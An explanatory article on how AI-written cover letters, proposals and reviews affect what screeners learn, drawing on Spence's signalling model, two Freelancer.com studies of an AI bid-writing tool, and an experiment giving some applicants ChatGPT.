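# Cover letters, grant proposals and reviews written by AI and screened by AI

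## What a written application tells its reader

People use cover letters, résumés and grant proposals to ask an organisation for something it cannot give to everyone. Peer reviews, in which researchers judge one another's papers before publication, and customer reviews of products are not requests, but their readers also make decisions based partly on what a stranger has written. Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now draft any of these texts in seconds. The organisations that receive them increasingly use software to sort them, sometimes before a person has looked at them.

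All these documents have many writers but few careful readers. Customer reviews have plenty of readers, but each shopper looks at only a handful. The form hardly varies, so a writer can learn or copy it. The reader has little time for each text.

The best figures come from hiring. Judd Kessler, an economist at the Wharton School, describes firms sorting through 250 or more candidates for one role. On Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short remote jobs, workers bid with a price and a brief written proposal. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, counted an average of 50.8 bids per job there in two popular categories during 2023. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on the same site and used clicks and rankings to estimate how many applications employers considered. Applications per job rose from about 29 before ChatGPT's release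 in November 2022 to about 63 afterwards, but by their estimate the number considered rose only from about 12 to about 17.

Readers spend little time on the applications they do look at. In ResumeGo's *Survey* of hiring professionals, most respondents said they first look at a résumé for under a minute, and at the cover letter for less. This is weak evidence, since ResumeGo sells résumé services and the respondents estimated their own habits. The company also cites a 2018 study by the job site TheLadders that found a far lower average of 7.4 seconds.

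### Spence's model of costly signals

An employer reading a letter wants to know how good the applicant will be at the work, but cannot observe this directly. The applicant may well know, but has an incentive to exaggerate, so a bare claim of ability is weak evidence. The employer has to look for a signal, which is something observable that gives information about the hidden quality. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, gave the standard account of when signals work. He compared hiring to buying a lottery ticket, because the employer pays first and learns only later what the worker is worth.

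Spence's central condition is that a signal can separate good applicants from the rest only if it costs the good ones less to produce, counting time and mental strain as well as money. Otherwise everyone faces the same offer and the same cost, so everyone makes the same choice and the employer learns nothing from it. A signal that is informative because of this difference in cost is called a costly signal. Spence's example was education, but a letter works the same way.

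Suppose that half of all applicants are able workers, each worth 200 to an employer, and the other half are worth 100 each. Writing a tailored letter, one that closely answers the particular job post, takes time and effort worth 20 to an able worker and 120 to the others, who find it much harder. The employer believes that anyone who sends a tailored letter is able, so pays 200 to those who send one and 100 to those who don't. Able workers write the letter because it leaves them with 180 instead of 100. The others don't, because it would leave them with 80 instead of 100. Since only able workers send tailored letters, the employer's experience always confirms the belief. Spence called this kind of self-confirming state an equilibrium.

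If AI cuts the cost of a letter to 1 for everybody, everyone writes one, because the old rate of pay would leave anyone with 199 after that cost. The employer then finds that people who send letters are worth 150 on average and can pay only that. After the cost of the letter, the able drop from 180 to 149, and the others rise from 100 to 149. Nobody gains by leaving the letter out, because the employer would assume that an applicant without one was less able and offer 100. The letter therefore remains a requirement, even though employers no longer learn anything from it. Spence saw this possibility too, and wrote that "there can be stable prerequisites for jobs that convey no information".

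The letter can lose its value gradually. Suppose AI only halves the two costs of writing, to 10 for the able and 60 for the others. If the employer still paid 200 to everyone who wrote, all the others would write too, since they would keep 140 instead of 100. But if they all wrote and pay fell to 150, they would keep only 90 and would do better not to write. In equilibrium, two-thirds of the others write, the average sender is worth 160, and the others end up with 100 whether they write or not. With these numbers, the letter can identify the able perfectly as long as it costs the others more than 100. As that cost falls from 100 to 50, the letter becomes less informative. Below 50, everyone writes, even if writing still costs the able less.

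| Cost of a letter to the able / the others | Who writes | Pay with a letter | The able keep | The others keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 / 120 | The able only | 200 | 180 | 100 |
| 10 / 60 | The able and two-thirds of the others | 160 | 150 | 100 |
| 1 / 1 | Everyone | 150 | 149 | 149 |

In the example, letters that take little effort to write cause no overall loss. The employer hires everyone either way, income moves from the able to the others, and people waste less effort on letters. In Spence's numbers, with two groups of equal size, even the able would have preferred a world without signalling, because schooling cost them more than it raised their pay above the average wage. But when sixty people apply for one post, an employer who cannot tell them apart will, half the time, give the job to someone worth 100. Spence granted that signals help to put the right people in the right jobs.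 How much it matters that letters have become easy to write therefore depends on how important it is to choose the right applicant, and on what else the employer can use to choose.

What an application tells its reader also depends on who benefits most from the software. The example assumes that AI makes a good letter equally easy for everyone to write, which might not be true. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) uses a formal model to show that applicants' access to AI can either raise or lower an evaluator's mistakes, depending on how it changes the signals of experts compared with those of non-experts. If an able worker knows what to ask for and can spot a bad draft, while a weaker one sends whatever the software produces, the gap between their letters could widen. Screening accuracy, meaning how closely an evaluator's judgement matches the applicants' true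 quality, could therefore rise or fall, and only measurement can show which.

*Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) describes a rival explanation of why good writing gets people hired, which it calls the "clarity view". On this view, a well-written résumé makes it easier for the employer to see the facts that are already there, so help with writing is harmless or even beneficial. On the signalling view, that help hides something about the applicant, and employers should end up disappointed in the people they hire.

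In the summer of 2021 the three researchers tested this on an online labour market with 480,948 new jobseekers. Half of them got software that underlined errors in their profiles and suggested corrections. This raised their chance of being hired by 8% (95% confidence interval 3% to 13%). Employers were no less satisfied with them, giving an average rating of 8.84 out of ten, compared with 8.835 for workers without the software.

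That is good evidence for the clarity view of correct prose. It is less relevant to tailored letters, because the software corrected sentences that jobseekers had already written, and a profile is a single text used for every job. The experiment did not reduce the effort of reading a particular job post and answering it, which is the effort that matters in the example above and that generative AI removes. The two views can both be right about different parts of an application. Galdin and Silbert's data suggest this, since before ChatGPT, employers on Freelancer.com would pay more for tailoring but not detectably more for general polish.

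### What a text can reveal besides ability

Real applicants differ in several ways, not just one as in Spence's model, and a letter can carry information about more than one of them. That makes it hard to say exactly what an employer loses when letters become easy to write.

A written application most directly shows effort. Someone who has clearly read the job post and thought about it has spent time, and may spend time on the job as well. Galdin and Silbert argue that a proposal written in under two minutes holds little intrinsic information about ability. It is informative because, in the market as it stood, better workers sent better proposals on average.

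In his Wharton column, Kessler treats interest in the particular job as a second signal, separate from quality, because when a good letter took hours, only people who were serious about a role would write one. This signal can work even if a letter takes every applicant the same effort. Suppose that effort is 30, measured in the same units as the gain from the job. A person who expects to gain 50 will write, and a person who expects to gain 10 will not. If the effort falls to 1, both will write. Applicants can now also send hundreds of tailored letters, so sending one no longer implies giving up the chance to write to another employer.

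A letter also shows the applicant's command of the language. For a job that involves writing, this is close to a work sample, and an employer who cannot tell whether a model wrote the letter loses that evidence. The loss is much smaller for other jobs, where the employer may also have stopped marking applicants down for weak language skills that are irrelevant to the work.

The remaining hidden fact is how well the writer knows the field, and in a grant proposal it probably matters most. In a short text, signs of this knowledge include some of the things Galdin and Silbert look for when scoring proposals, such as whether the writer understands the task's goal and complexity and offers evidence of relevant experience. The equivalent in a peer review is whether the reviewer understood the paper, and in a customer review, whether the reviewer ever used the product.

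Spence distinguished signals, which applicants can change, from "indices", which they cannot, and noted that a person's past record is an index once it has happened. A résumé contains both. A language model can describe five years in a job more attractively, but it cannot give the applicant that experience, and an employer can check it.

### Kinds of screener

A screener is any software that scores, ranks or rejects documents before a human reads them, or in place of a human reader. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) divides the usual hiring process into stages. Software first extracts the facts from a résumé and a job description, then converts both into a form it can compare, scores each applicant and draws up a shortlist. People make the final decision. Screeners differ mainly in how they make the comparison.

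The oldest kind of screening software matches keywords. The simplest version checks whether the words in the job post appear in the résumé. A better version gives more weight to rare words, usually with a formula called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). It multiplies a word's frequency in a document by log(N / (1 + n)), where N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 10,000 documents, a word that appears in 99 gets a factor of about 4.6, and a word that appears in 9,000 gets about 0.1. The name of an unusual programming language therefore counts for much more than a common word like "experience".

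Each document becomes a list of such weights, one for every word, and the software compares two lists by their cosine similarity, which here ranges from 0 (no weighted words in common) to 1 (the same words in the same proportions). Word order doesn't matter, so a letter that merely shuffled the words of the job post would score 1. Cui and colleagues use the same calculation to measure tailoring, so they judge how well a letter fits a job in roughly the same way as older screening software. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), which proposes screening résumés with language models, points out that keyword-based methods may miss suitable candidates.

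A newer kind of similarity score is designed to compare meaning. A neural network converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists even if they share few words. "Looked after elderly patients" can then match a post that asks for a geriatric carer. However, nobody can easily tell why one applicant scored higher than another, whereas with weighted keywords one can at least look at the words.

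The third method is to ask a language model for a grade. The employer gives it the job post, the application and instructions on what to look for. Galdin and Silbert did this for research with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. They had it score each proposal 0, 1 or 2 on nine questions, five about how well the text engaged with the specific post and four about general matters such as clear English and a professional tone. On a small sample, its scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other. An employer's instructions may be much looser than these nine questions. Punzi and colleagues add that the most widely used models are closed, so a company that builds a screener on one may be unable to find out how it arrives at its grades, even though European law holds the company responsible for the system.

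Unlike the other three, an AI-text detector estimates from wording alone whether a model wrote a text, which doesn't show whether the applicant is any good. Current detectors make enough mistakes that Cui and colleagues instead used the platform's own record of who had clicked on its writing tool.

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of recruitment software, found that systems in use keep keyword search, fixed filters and human review while adding newer models. One application may therefore have to pass several screeners with different criteria.

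### Who writes and who screens

A model can write the text, screen it, or do both, and the evidence for the three situations is of unequal quality.

The evidence is strongest where a model writes and a person reads. Freelancer.com's records cover millions of real bids and include callbacks, an employer's first contact with an applicant after reading the application. Researchers have also run experiments in which they controlled who could use AI. But software affects the outcome even on Freelancer.com, because the site ranks bids mostly by the worker's reputation and past performance, without regard to the proposal, and employers go through the list from the top.

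Much of the research on models that screen human-written applications consists of offline tests on private or synthetic data, and Zhao and Wei warn that such results may not carry over to other settings. They also object to treating employers' past behaviour as the right answer. The record looks the same whether an employer ignored a candidate who was unqualified, ignored one who was qualified but unappealing, or never saw the application, so a model that predicts employers' choices well does not necessarily pick better workers.

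When a language model both writes and screens applications, it may rate its own text above equivalent text by a person or another model, which researchers call self-preference. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports a related result, that AI evaluators prefer the output of particular models regardless of how good the candidate is. An applicant's score would then depend partly on which chatbot they used. Whether anyone misses out on a job as a result depends on how much weight the employer gives the score, which is much harder to observe.

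## Cover letters on Freelancer.com before and after an AI writing tool

Freelancer.com gave two teams of economists internal records, which they used to study what employers did once a model could write cover letters. Cui and colleagues followed the market for eight months around the launch of the site's writing tool in April 2023. Galdin and Silbert followed coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024, a period that also includes the release of ChatGPT, and then simulated a market in which letters carry no information. Their findings about the letters closely match, but their findings about wages and hiring seem to conflict.

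### The market and the tool

Workers bid on a task, such as adding a scrolling section to a website. The employer can then open a private chat with some of them, which Cui and colleagues count as a callback, and hires one worker or nobody. Afterwards the employer and the worker rate each other. In Galdin and Silbert's data, more than 99.9% of applications came from workers who had never worked for the employer before, so the employer could judge them only by the price, the letter and the worker's public record.

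Bidding is free, but the site limits how many bids a worker can send. In 2023 a free member could send 6 bids a month, a Basic member paying $4.99 could send 50, and a Plus member paying $8.95 could send 100.

On 19 April 2023, Freelancer.com launched the AI Bid Writer without advance notice. One click generates a letter from the job post and the worker's profile, and the worker can edit it or send it as is. Only members on the Plus plan or higher could use the tool, at no extra charge. The researchers could see which plan a worker had and whether the tool had written a letter, but employers could see neither.

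Workers with access sent 85% of all bids, and 65% of these workers tried the tool at least once. About 47% of workers used it for fewer than a tenth of their bids, and about 26% used it for more than nine-tenths. The tool wrote 16.8% of all letters sent after the launch.

### How far the letters changed

Cui and colleagues analysed 5.8 million bids on 114,000 jobs in internet marketing and PHP, a programming language for websites. They measured tailoring by weighted keyword overlap, which reflects shared vocabulary but not politeness. Among four letters they print for a single job, two from the AI tool scored 0.541 and 0.354, a human-written one ending "Plz chat now bro!" scored 0.339, and a generic list of the worker's virtues scored 0.001. Even so, before the tool launched, a letter that scored one standard deviation higher than another had a 17% better chance of winning the job.

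To find the tool's effect on letters, the researchers used difference-in-differences, which here meant comparing the change among workers with access to the change among workers without it. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as longer job posts, cancels out. They kept only workers who were active both before and after the launch and whose access never changed, which left 18,248 people, 3,853 of them with access. Workers with access sent about 19 bids in an active week, while the others sent about 2. But the two groups' letters were similarly tailored before the launch, with averages of 0.122 and 0.112.

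The release of GPT-4 complicates this comparison. OpenAI put out that model on 14 March 2023, five weeks before the site launched its tool. Busy workers on paid plans may have been quicker to adopt it, and the gap this opened between the groups could look like an effect of the AI Bid Writer. The researchers therefore estimated an equation with a separate term for each event:

tailoring = worker's usual level + month's level + λ (access × after 14 March) + β (access × after 19 April) + controls + error

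The λ term measures any gap that opened when GPT-4 came out, and β measures only the further gap after the tool arrived. The method relies on GPT-4's effect having settled within a month. If busy workers kept taking up GPT-4 through the spring, β would include some of that effect. In a sensitivity test, the first month's rise in tailoring stays statistically significant even if the groups drifted apart after the launch by up to 38% more than the largest drift seen before it.

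Access to the tool raised the tailoring of cover letters by 0.16 standard deviations, or 19% of the earlier average. Workers with access wrote most of their letters without the tool, so the effect on letters written with it was much larger, at 1.31 standard deviations. The researchers estimated this by using access as an instrument for use, which in effect divides the average gain by the share of bids in which access led someone to use the tool, about 12%.

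Weaker writers gained the most. A worker whose earlier letters were one standard deviation more tailored than average gained only about half as much as the average worker, so by this measure the tool narrowed the gap between applicants. Some of the narrowing may be regression to the mean, because workers who happened to score high before April would tend to score lower afterwards even without the tool. The published equation does not correct for this.

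Galdin and Silbert worried that keyword overlap rewards workers for pasting in phrases from the job post, so they told the language model that graded their letters to ignore copied text. Points for engaging with the specific post count double, and the total runs from 0 to 18:

score = (18/28) × (2 × points for the specific post + general points)

A letter with 5 of the 10 points for the specific post and 4 of the 8 general points scores 9. If a letter differs by less than 4% from another the same worker sent, it gets no points for the specific post.

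Letters averaged 5.2 on this scale before ChatGPT. In the spring and summer of 2024, letters from the site's AI tool averaged 11.9. Across all applications, the standard deviation of the scores rose from 3.0 to 4.6, because many workers still sent poor letters. Employers could still tell a well-fitted letter from a badly fitted one, but these scores don't show whether they still cared about the difference.

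### How employers reacted

If employers had cared about cover letters as much as before, workers with access to the tool should have received clearly more callbacks. The evidence that they did is weak. Cui and colleagues estimate that access raised the chance of a callback by 5.2%, from a base of about 7 in 100 bids. This is significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level, and it doesn't hold up once we allow for even modest differences in how the two groups' callback rates would have changed without the tool. An earlier version of the paper, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), stated in its abstract that access raised callback rates. The November 2026 version more accurately calls the result suggestive and not robust.

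The evidence on how employers weighed the letters is much stronger. The researchers estimated how callbacks related to three things employers can see in a bid (its tailoring, the worker's reputation and the price) before and after the launch. Before the launch, a bid with one standard deviation more tailoring was about half a percentage point more likely to get a callback. Afterwards the difference was about a quarter of a point, a fall of 52%. The link between tailoring and job offers disappeared.

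This comparison covers the whole market before and after the launch, with no group of employers unaffected by the tool, so other events in the spring of 2023 could have contributed to the drop. But the drop came in the tool's first month, even when the researchers allowed for a separate shift at GPT-4's release, and it lasted. It also doesn't seem to be an artefact of better letters. If employers only wanted a letter that was good enough, and AI lifted most letters over that bar, tailoring would seem to matter less even though employers' preferences hadn't changed. In that case, the reward before the launch should have levelled off beyond some degree of tailoring. Instead, it rose across the whole range, and after the launch it was lower at every level.

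Workers who didn't use the tool lost out too. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for other letters. Employers may have recognised some of the AI letters, but they also seem to have trusted tailored letters less in general. The loss to people who wrote their own letters is uncertain, because the site could track only the use of its own tool and some of the other letters may have come from ChatGPT.

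Employers who had hired on the site before the launch gave tailoring 51% less weight after it, and newer employers gave it 28% less. Few employers hire there repeatedly, so they are unlikely to have learned this by hiring several disappointing workers. Cui and colleagues suggest that the experienced employers knew what applications used to look like and noticed the change.

Galdin and Silbert also measured this change in dollars by estimating how employers trade off a better letter against a lower bid, counting only the applications that employers probably looked at. Before ChatGPT, a letter one standard deviation better improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the bid by $26, in a market where the average winning bid was $113. By the spring and summer of 2024, it was worth about $15. The value of a single point fell more steeply, by almost two-thirds, because scores had become more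 spread out and a standard deviation now covered more points.

In their longer record, a letter three points better raised the chance of being hired by 30 to 40% in 2021 and 2022. That advantage started to shrink soon after ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and fell to about 10% after the site launched its own tool. Cui and colleagues' "before" period starts in January 2023, after the decline had begun, so their 52% probably understates the total loss.

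The two teams sampled different jobs and measured tailoring differently, though copying can easily inflate one of the measures. Both found that employers came to care much less about a well-fitted letter, which makes this the best-supported finding from the site.

Employers turned to reputation instead. In Cui and colleagues' data, the link between callbacks and the site's reputation score, which summarises a worker's past jobs and reviews, grew by 22% after the launch. Employers can see most of what goes into the score. Its link with final offers did not change, so employers seem to have used reputation mainly to decide whom to talk to. Galdin and Silbert's estimates show a similar shift over a longer period. Before ChatGPT, a reputation one standard deviation higher was worth as much to employers as a $28 cut in the bid, and in 2024 it was worth as much as a $46 cut.

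### Why the letters used to help

Galdin and Silbert argue that employers valued a letter tailored to the job because they could judge from it how much effort the worker had made, and from that effort how the job would go. They checked each step of this argument.

The researchers measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the job post and the submission of the bid. Before ChatGPT, this averaged a minute and a half. When the same worker spent twice as long, the letter scored about 0.4 points higher, so the link between effort and score does not arise simply because careful people are also good writers.

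They then looked at 8,185 workers who were hired before ChatGPT. Each extra point in a letter's score was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance that the worker would finish the job and get five stars. Among workers with similar reputations, prices and countries, the figure was 1.6 points. It dropped to 0.9 once they also accounted for the time spent on the application. Doubling that time was associated with an increase of about 3.5 points. Much of the letter's predictive value therefore came from reflecting the worker's effort, which the employer couldn't see directly.

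These figures may be distorted because they cover only people who got the job. An employer who hires someone despite a poor letter probably liked something else about them. Galdin and Silbert point out that this would make letters look less informative than they were.

After ChatGPT's release, letters written with the site's tool scored slightly lower when workers spent longer on them. Across all hired workers in 2024, the letter score no longer predicted a five-star job. That sample of 1,659 workers is smaller than the earlier one, but large enough to rule out a link as strong as the old one. The time a worker spent still predicted success almost as well as before. Conscientious workers were still applying, but employers could no longer identify them by their letters.

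Cui and colleagues also timed the gap between a worker's click on the tool and the submission of the bid. Workers sent more than three-quarters of the drafts within a minute, presumably with little or no change. Workers who had tailored their earlier letters more took longer. When the same worker spent about three minutes more on a draft, the chance of winning the job was 0.29 percentage points higher, a large difference given that only 0.44% of AI-assisted bids won.

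The researchers warn against concluding that editing causes workers to win more jobs. Workers might spend longer editing letters for the jobs that suit them best, which they would be more likely to win anyway. Still, the finding is surprising, because AI letters that took longer scored lower for tailoring. If editing does help, employers must like something about edited letters that the tailoring score doesn't measure, perhaps that they sound less like the other letters.

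### A simulated market without letters

None of this shows how much worse employers now choose, because other things changed besides the letters. Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* explains that employers may have started giving some tasks to AI, and workers may have started choosing different jobs. To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert built a mathematical model of the market, fitted it to data from before ChatGPT and then removed the letters from the model.

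In the model, each worker who finds a job post knows two things that the employer doesn't. One is ability at this task, a. The other is c, the lowest payment that would make the job worth doing. The worker chooses a price b and an amount of effort e to put into the letter, so as to make this expected gain as large as possible:

P(b, e) × (b − c) − e² / (2 exp(a))

P is the chance of winning, which falls as the price rises and increases with effort. The last term is the cost of writing, which the worker bears whether or not the bid wins. This cost is lower for more able workers, which is Spence's condition for an informative signal.

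More effort produces a better letter on average. The employer looks at some of the bids and estimates each of those workers' ability from their letter, reputation, country and time of arrival. The employer then hires the worker with the best combination of estimated ability, price and public record, or hires nobody. In equilibrium the employer's estimates are right on average.

Nobody can observe a or c, so the researchers worked backwards from what people did. They first estimated how the chance of winning depends on price and effort. If workers choose their prices well, a slightly higher price must gain them as much when they win as it loses them in lower odds, which implies

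c = b − P / (fall in P for each extra dollar)

Suppose a worker bids $150 with a 2% chance of winning, and each extra dollar would lower that chance by 0.02 percentage points. The fraction is then 2/0.02 = 100, so the job must cost this worker $150 − $100 = $50. Ability is inferred in the same way. If someone spends a long time on a letter for a small improvement in the odds, the effort must be a small burden to them, and the model counts them as able.

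The researchers thus inferred "ability" from how long people spent on their applications, after adjusting for workers who write unusually fast. This is the weakest point of the analysis, because workers might also take longer if they badly need the job or have little else to do, and that would raise their estimated ability. However, among workers who were hired, estimated ability did predict whether they finished with five stars. The cost estimates are also odd in that more than a quarter of workers appear willing to pay to be hired. Galdin and Silbert attribute this to the value of building a reputation, which the model leaves out.

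By these estimates, employers would pay $97 more for a worker at the 80th percentile of ability than for one at the 20th. A worker's reputation, country and time of arrival together account for only about 3% of the differences in ability, so without a letter employers can barely tell more able workers from less able ones. More able workers also tend to need somewhat higher pay, though the correlation is a modest 0.19.

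In the simulated market without letters, workers choose only a price, and employers assume that everyone with the same public record has the same ability. Employers hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often than before and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers who need high pay are hired 24% less often, the largest drop, because their letters used to justify their prices. Workers with low ability and high costs have the largest relative gain, 39%, but still win few jobs.

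Average wages fall by 5%, since a low price is now one of the few ways to stand out. The share of jobs that end in a hire falls by 1.5%. Workers as a group lose 4% of their surplus, meaning what they earn beyond their costs. Employers gain slightly, because they save about as much on wages as they lose in quality. Total surplus falls by only 1%.

That last figure is small for such a large change in who gets the work, because the weaker workers who replace better ones are cheaper to employ and nobody spends time on letters any more. Losing informative letters therefore hardly affects the total here, but it matters a good deal to the able workers who lose jobs. It may also matter to people deciding whether to become good at this kind of work, though the model doesn't cover that decision.

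Newcomers also lose in the simulation. Employers hire workers with no record on the site 6.7% less often and workers with a low reputation 7.5% less often, while they hire those with a high reputation 2.2% more often. In the model, a high reputation is worth about $87 more than none at equal price and ability, and a good letter was one of the few ways a newcomer could offset that advantage. Newcomers seem to have known this, as before ChatGPT they typically spent around twice as long on an application as workers with high reputations. The model also estimates that they were more able on average than highly rated workers from the same region who arrived at the same stage of bidding, though this again assumes that time spent on an application reflects ability.

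Neither team reports how newcomers' actual success changed after the tool arrived, so these losses remain a prediction. The prediction is plausible because real employers did start to give reputation more weight. A shift towards reputation also reinforces itself, because workers can earn a reputation only by being hired. According to Tuck School of Business, Galdin suggests that employers hire someone for the first 10% of a job and see how it goes. This would give unknown workers another way to prove themselves.

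### Why wages and hiring didn't move

Galdin and Silbert's simulation predicts lower wages and slightly fewer hires. Cui and colleagues plotted the shares of jobs that led to an interview, a hire and a finished task, along with the average bid and the average winning bid, and saw no change in any of them in the months after the AI writing tool launched. A simple comparison of Galdin and Silbert's data from before and after ChatGPT gives a third set of figures.

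| | Simulation without letters | Galdin and Silbert's raw data, before and after ChatGPT | Cui and colleagues, before and after the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average winning bid | −5% | −5% | No visible change |
| Share of jobs that end in a hire | −1.5% | −3% | No visible change |
| Who gets hired, by ability | Fewer able workers | Not measured | Not measured |

The raw data are weak evidence for the simulation, even though they seem to match it strikingly well. Applications per job more than doubled over those years, and the average bid, winning or not, fell by 4%. Either change could have lowered winning bids even if employers had read letters exactly as before.

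Much of the gap probably comes from the size of the change. The simulation removes letters completely, whereas in Cui and colleagues' data the link between letters and callbacks fell by half, from a level that ChatGPT had already lowered. If half the loss of information has half the effect, hiring should fall by less than 1% and wages by 2 or 3%. The drop in hiring would be about 0.3 percentage points, which is too small to detect. With about 107,000 jobs and a hiring rate near 40%, chance alone would typically move the before-and-after difference by about that much.

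The lack of a fall in wages is harder to explain, because a drop of even 2 or 3% should be detectable in so many bids. Part of the reason may be that the simulation compares two settled markets, in which every worker has found the best price for the new conditions, while Cui and colleagues observed only the first five months. Employers can immediately change how they read a letter, but a worker who has always bid $100 may lose many jobs before concluding that $95 would be better, and workers on this site often bid in round numbers.

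Another explanation, from Cui and colleagues, is that employers came to rely on reputation instead of letters, which kept the market working. This would explain why the number of hires held steady, but it is less convincing about their quality, since employers in the simulation can also see reputation and still choose worse workers. Galdin and Silbert estimate that a worker's record is a very weak guide to the kind of ability that letters used to reveal.

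The model may also be somewhat wrong about wages. Its simulated market with letters has an average winning bid of $108, while the real average before ChatGPT was $113. This error is about as large as the change the model predicts. It may cancel out in a comparison of two simulations, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on the 5% figure.

Cui and colleagues' data don't test the most important prediction, that employers hire able workers less often. Workers finished as many jobs as before, but mediocre programmers can finish jobs too. For now, it seems reasonable to treat employers' loss of interest in tailored letters as established, the shift towards weaker workers as likely but of uncertain size, and the effect on wages as an open question.

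### How far this applies to ordinary jobs

Ordinary employers also pick a few people to talk to from many applicants, so the basic mechanism should apply to them too. The consequences could be better or worse than on Freelancer.com, depending on what else employers can learn about applicants and when.

Losing the cover letter as a signal does less harm on Freelancer.com than in most hiring, because employers there can see how previous clients rated a worker on similar tasks. Most employers elsewhere have only a résumé and perhaps a reference from someone the applicant chose. People applying for a first job or for college may have no record at all, and Cui and colleagues expect the loss of an informative letter to do more harm in those cases.

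The monthly limits on bids may be why applications didn't surge when the tool launched, although the number per job did grow over the longer period that Galdin and Silbert studied. Most job seekers elsewhere face no such limit. Cui and colleagues cite a LinkedIn report that applications rose by 45% in a year, an increase that press coverage linked to AI.

A company filling a permanent post, however, rarely hires on the strength of a letter. It interviews people and may set them a test, so a misleading letter is more likely to waste an hour of someone's time than to lead to a bad hire. Applicants for ordinary jobs also seldom compete by offering to work for less. Much of the simulated harm to able workers comes from rivals undercutting them, so the harm would be smaller where the employer sets the pay.

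The evidence is also limited by its date, since the clearest results concern a one-click tool from 2023, when many employers had barely heard of AI writing tools. Letters on the site kept improving by Galdin and Silbert's measure into 2024, and current models write far better than the models of that time. If anything, employers today have more reason to discount a well-tailored letter than the employers in these data did.

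*Labor market signals* (2026), a study from Tilburg University in the Netherlands, found partly similar results outside freelancing. Language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not bring more invitations to interview. The improvements were mostly in the standard passages, which influence recruiters less. The study's registry entry, *Cover Letter Evaluations and LLMs*, dates the part on recruiters' perceptions to November 2024. When those recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they valued good human-written letters more highly. Employers on Freelancer.com, by contrast, gave less credit even to letters written without the site's tool, perhaps because they could not tell which those were.

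Neither Freelancer.com study can compare an employer's judgement with an independent measure of how good each applicant was. That comparison requires an experiment like the one in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*.

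## Experiments that gave some applicants ChatGPT

In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright recruited writers whose work history they already knew, so they could check readers' judgements against the truth. They also built a model to predict when AI help would hurt readers.

### A model of uneven help

The model treats the quality of a letter or pitch as a sum:

quality = effort + expertise + AI boost + noise

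The reader wants to know the writer's expertise but sees only the total of expertise, boost and noise. The boost is how much AI improves that writer's text, and noise is everything else, such as luck. The reader knows whether AI was available, but not how much it helped a given writer.

Effort makes no difference to the reader's accuracy. Everyone in the model gains equally from a slightly better text and finds effort equally costly, so everyone chooses the same amount and the reader can subtract it. The reader's best guess about expertise then has an average squared error of

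(1 − ρ²) × variance of expertise

where ρ is the correlation between expertise and the quality of the text. If ρ is 1, the reader makes no mistakes. If ρ is 0, the text is useless and the reader can only guess that everyone is average.

If AI improved every text by the same amount, the reader would subtract that too and could judge expertise just as well. Expertise shows in the text itself, so AI can hide it only by helping some people more than others. In the example based on Spence's model, by contrast, the employer learned only from who bothered to write a letter, and so learned nothing once everyone could write one with little effort.

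What matters most is therefore who gets the larger boost. The covariance of boost and expertise is positive if experts tend to gain more from AI, and negative if non-experts do. Write V for the variance of expertise, B for the variance of the boost, N for the variance of the noise and C for the covariance. Then

ρ² = (V + C)² / (V × (V + 2C + B + N))

Suppose V and N are both 1 and B is 0.5. Without AI, B and C drop out, so ρ² is 1/2 and the average error is 0.50. With AI and a covariance of −0.3, ρ² is 0.49/1.9, or about 0.26, and the error rises to 0.74.

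| | Gain in quality per unit of expertise | Variance unrelated to expertise | ρ² | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AI, covariance −0.3 | 0.7 | 1.41 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| AI, covariance 0 | 1.0 | 1.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| AI, covariance +0.6 | 1.6 | 1.14 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

The result follows from the first two columns of figures. Part of the boost depends on expertise, and it widens or narrows the gap between strong and weak writers. Someone with one more unit of expertise writes a text that is 1.6 units better if the covariance is +0.6, but only 0.7 units better if it is −0.3. The rest of the boost is unrelated to expertise, perhaps because some people happen to be good at prompting, and it adds noise for the reader, so AI does harm even at a covariance of zero. For the reader to be better off with AI, experts must gain enough more than others to make up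 for this noise, which with these numbers requires a covariance above about 0.21.

The formula also allows a case in which AI helps non-experts so much that experts stand out for their worse letters. In this example, that would require a covariance below −1.21, but the variances prevent it from going below −0.71. The researchers also doubt that this case occurs in practice.

They find the opposite case more realistic. They mention an informal test by Cleo Abram, who makes popular science videos. Abram and a professional artist each made pictures with and without DALL·E, an image generator, and 3,000 people rated them blind. Both did better with the software, but the artist gained more, having the technical vocabulary to ask for specific effects. The test compared only two people, so it shows only that the case is possible.

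### Experts and bluffers

The main experiment took place in the spring and summer of 2023. The researchers recruited 343 writers and 801 readers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. About half wrote or judged job applications, and the rest wrote or judged start-up pitches. Each applicant had experience in data science or management consulting, and each entrepreneur had experience in retail or education.

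Everyone wrote one text as an expert in their own field and one for the other field, in which they had to make their experience sound as relevant as they could. They could then rewrite both with ChatGPT, so each person produced four texts.

The readers had experience hiring or investing in the field, and each judged eight texts. The researchers told them that some writers were exaggerating, which texts were written with help from ChatGPT, and that qualified and unqualified people had used it equally often. For each text, readers estimated the chance that the writer had really worked in the field, gave a rating from one to five, and said how much they would pay for more information.

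ChatGPT raised the average rating only from 2.83 to 2.91, although the language rose from a final-year high-school level to a final-year college level by a standard readability formula. The ratings also varied about 9% less. On average, readers put the chance of expertise at 45% with or without ChatGPT, so they seem to have attributed the better writing to the software.

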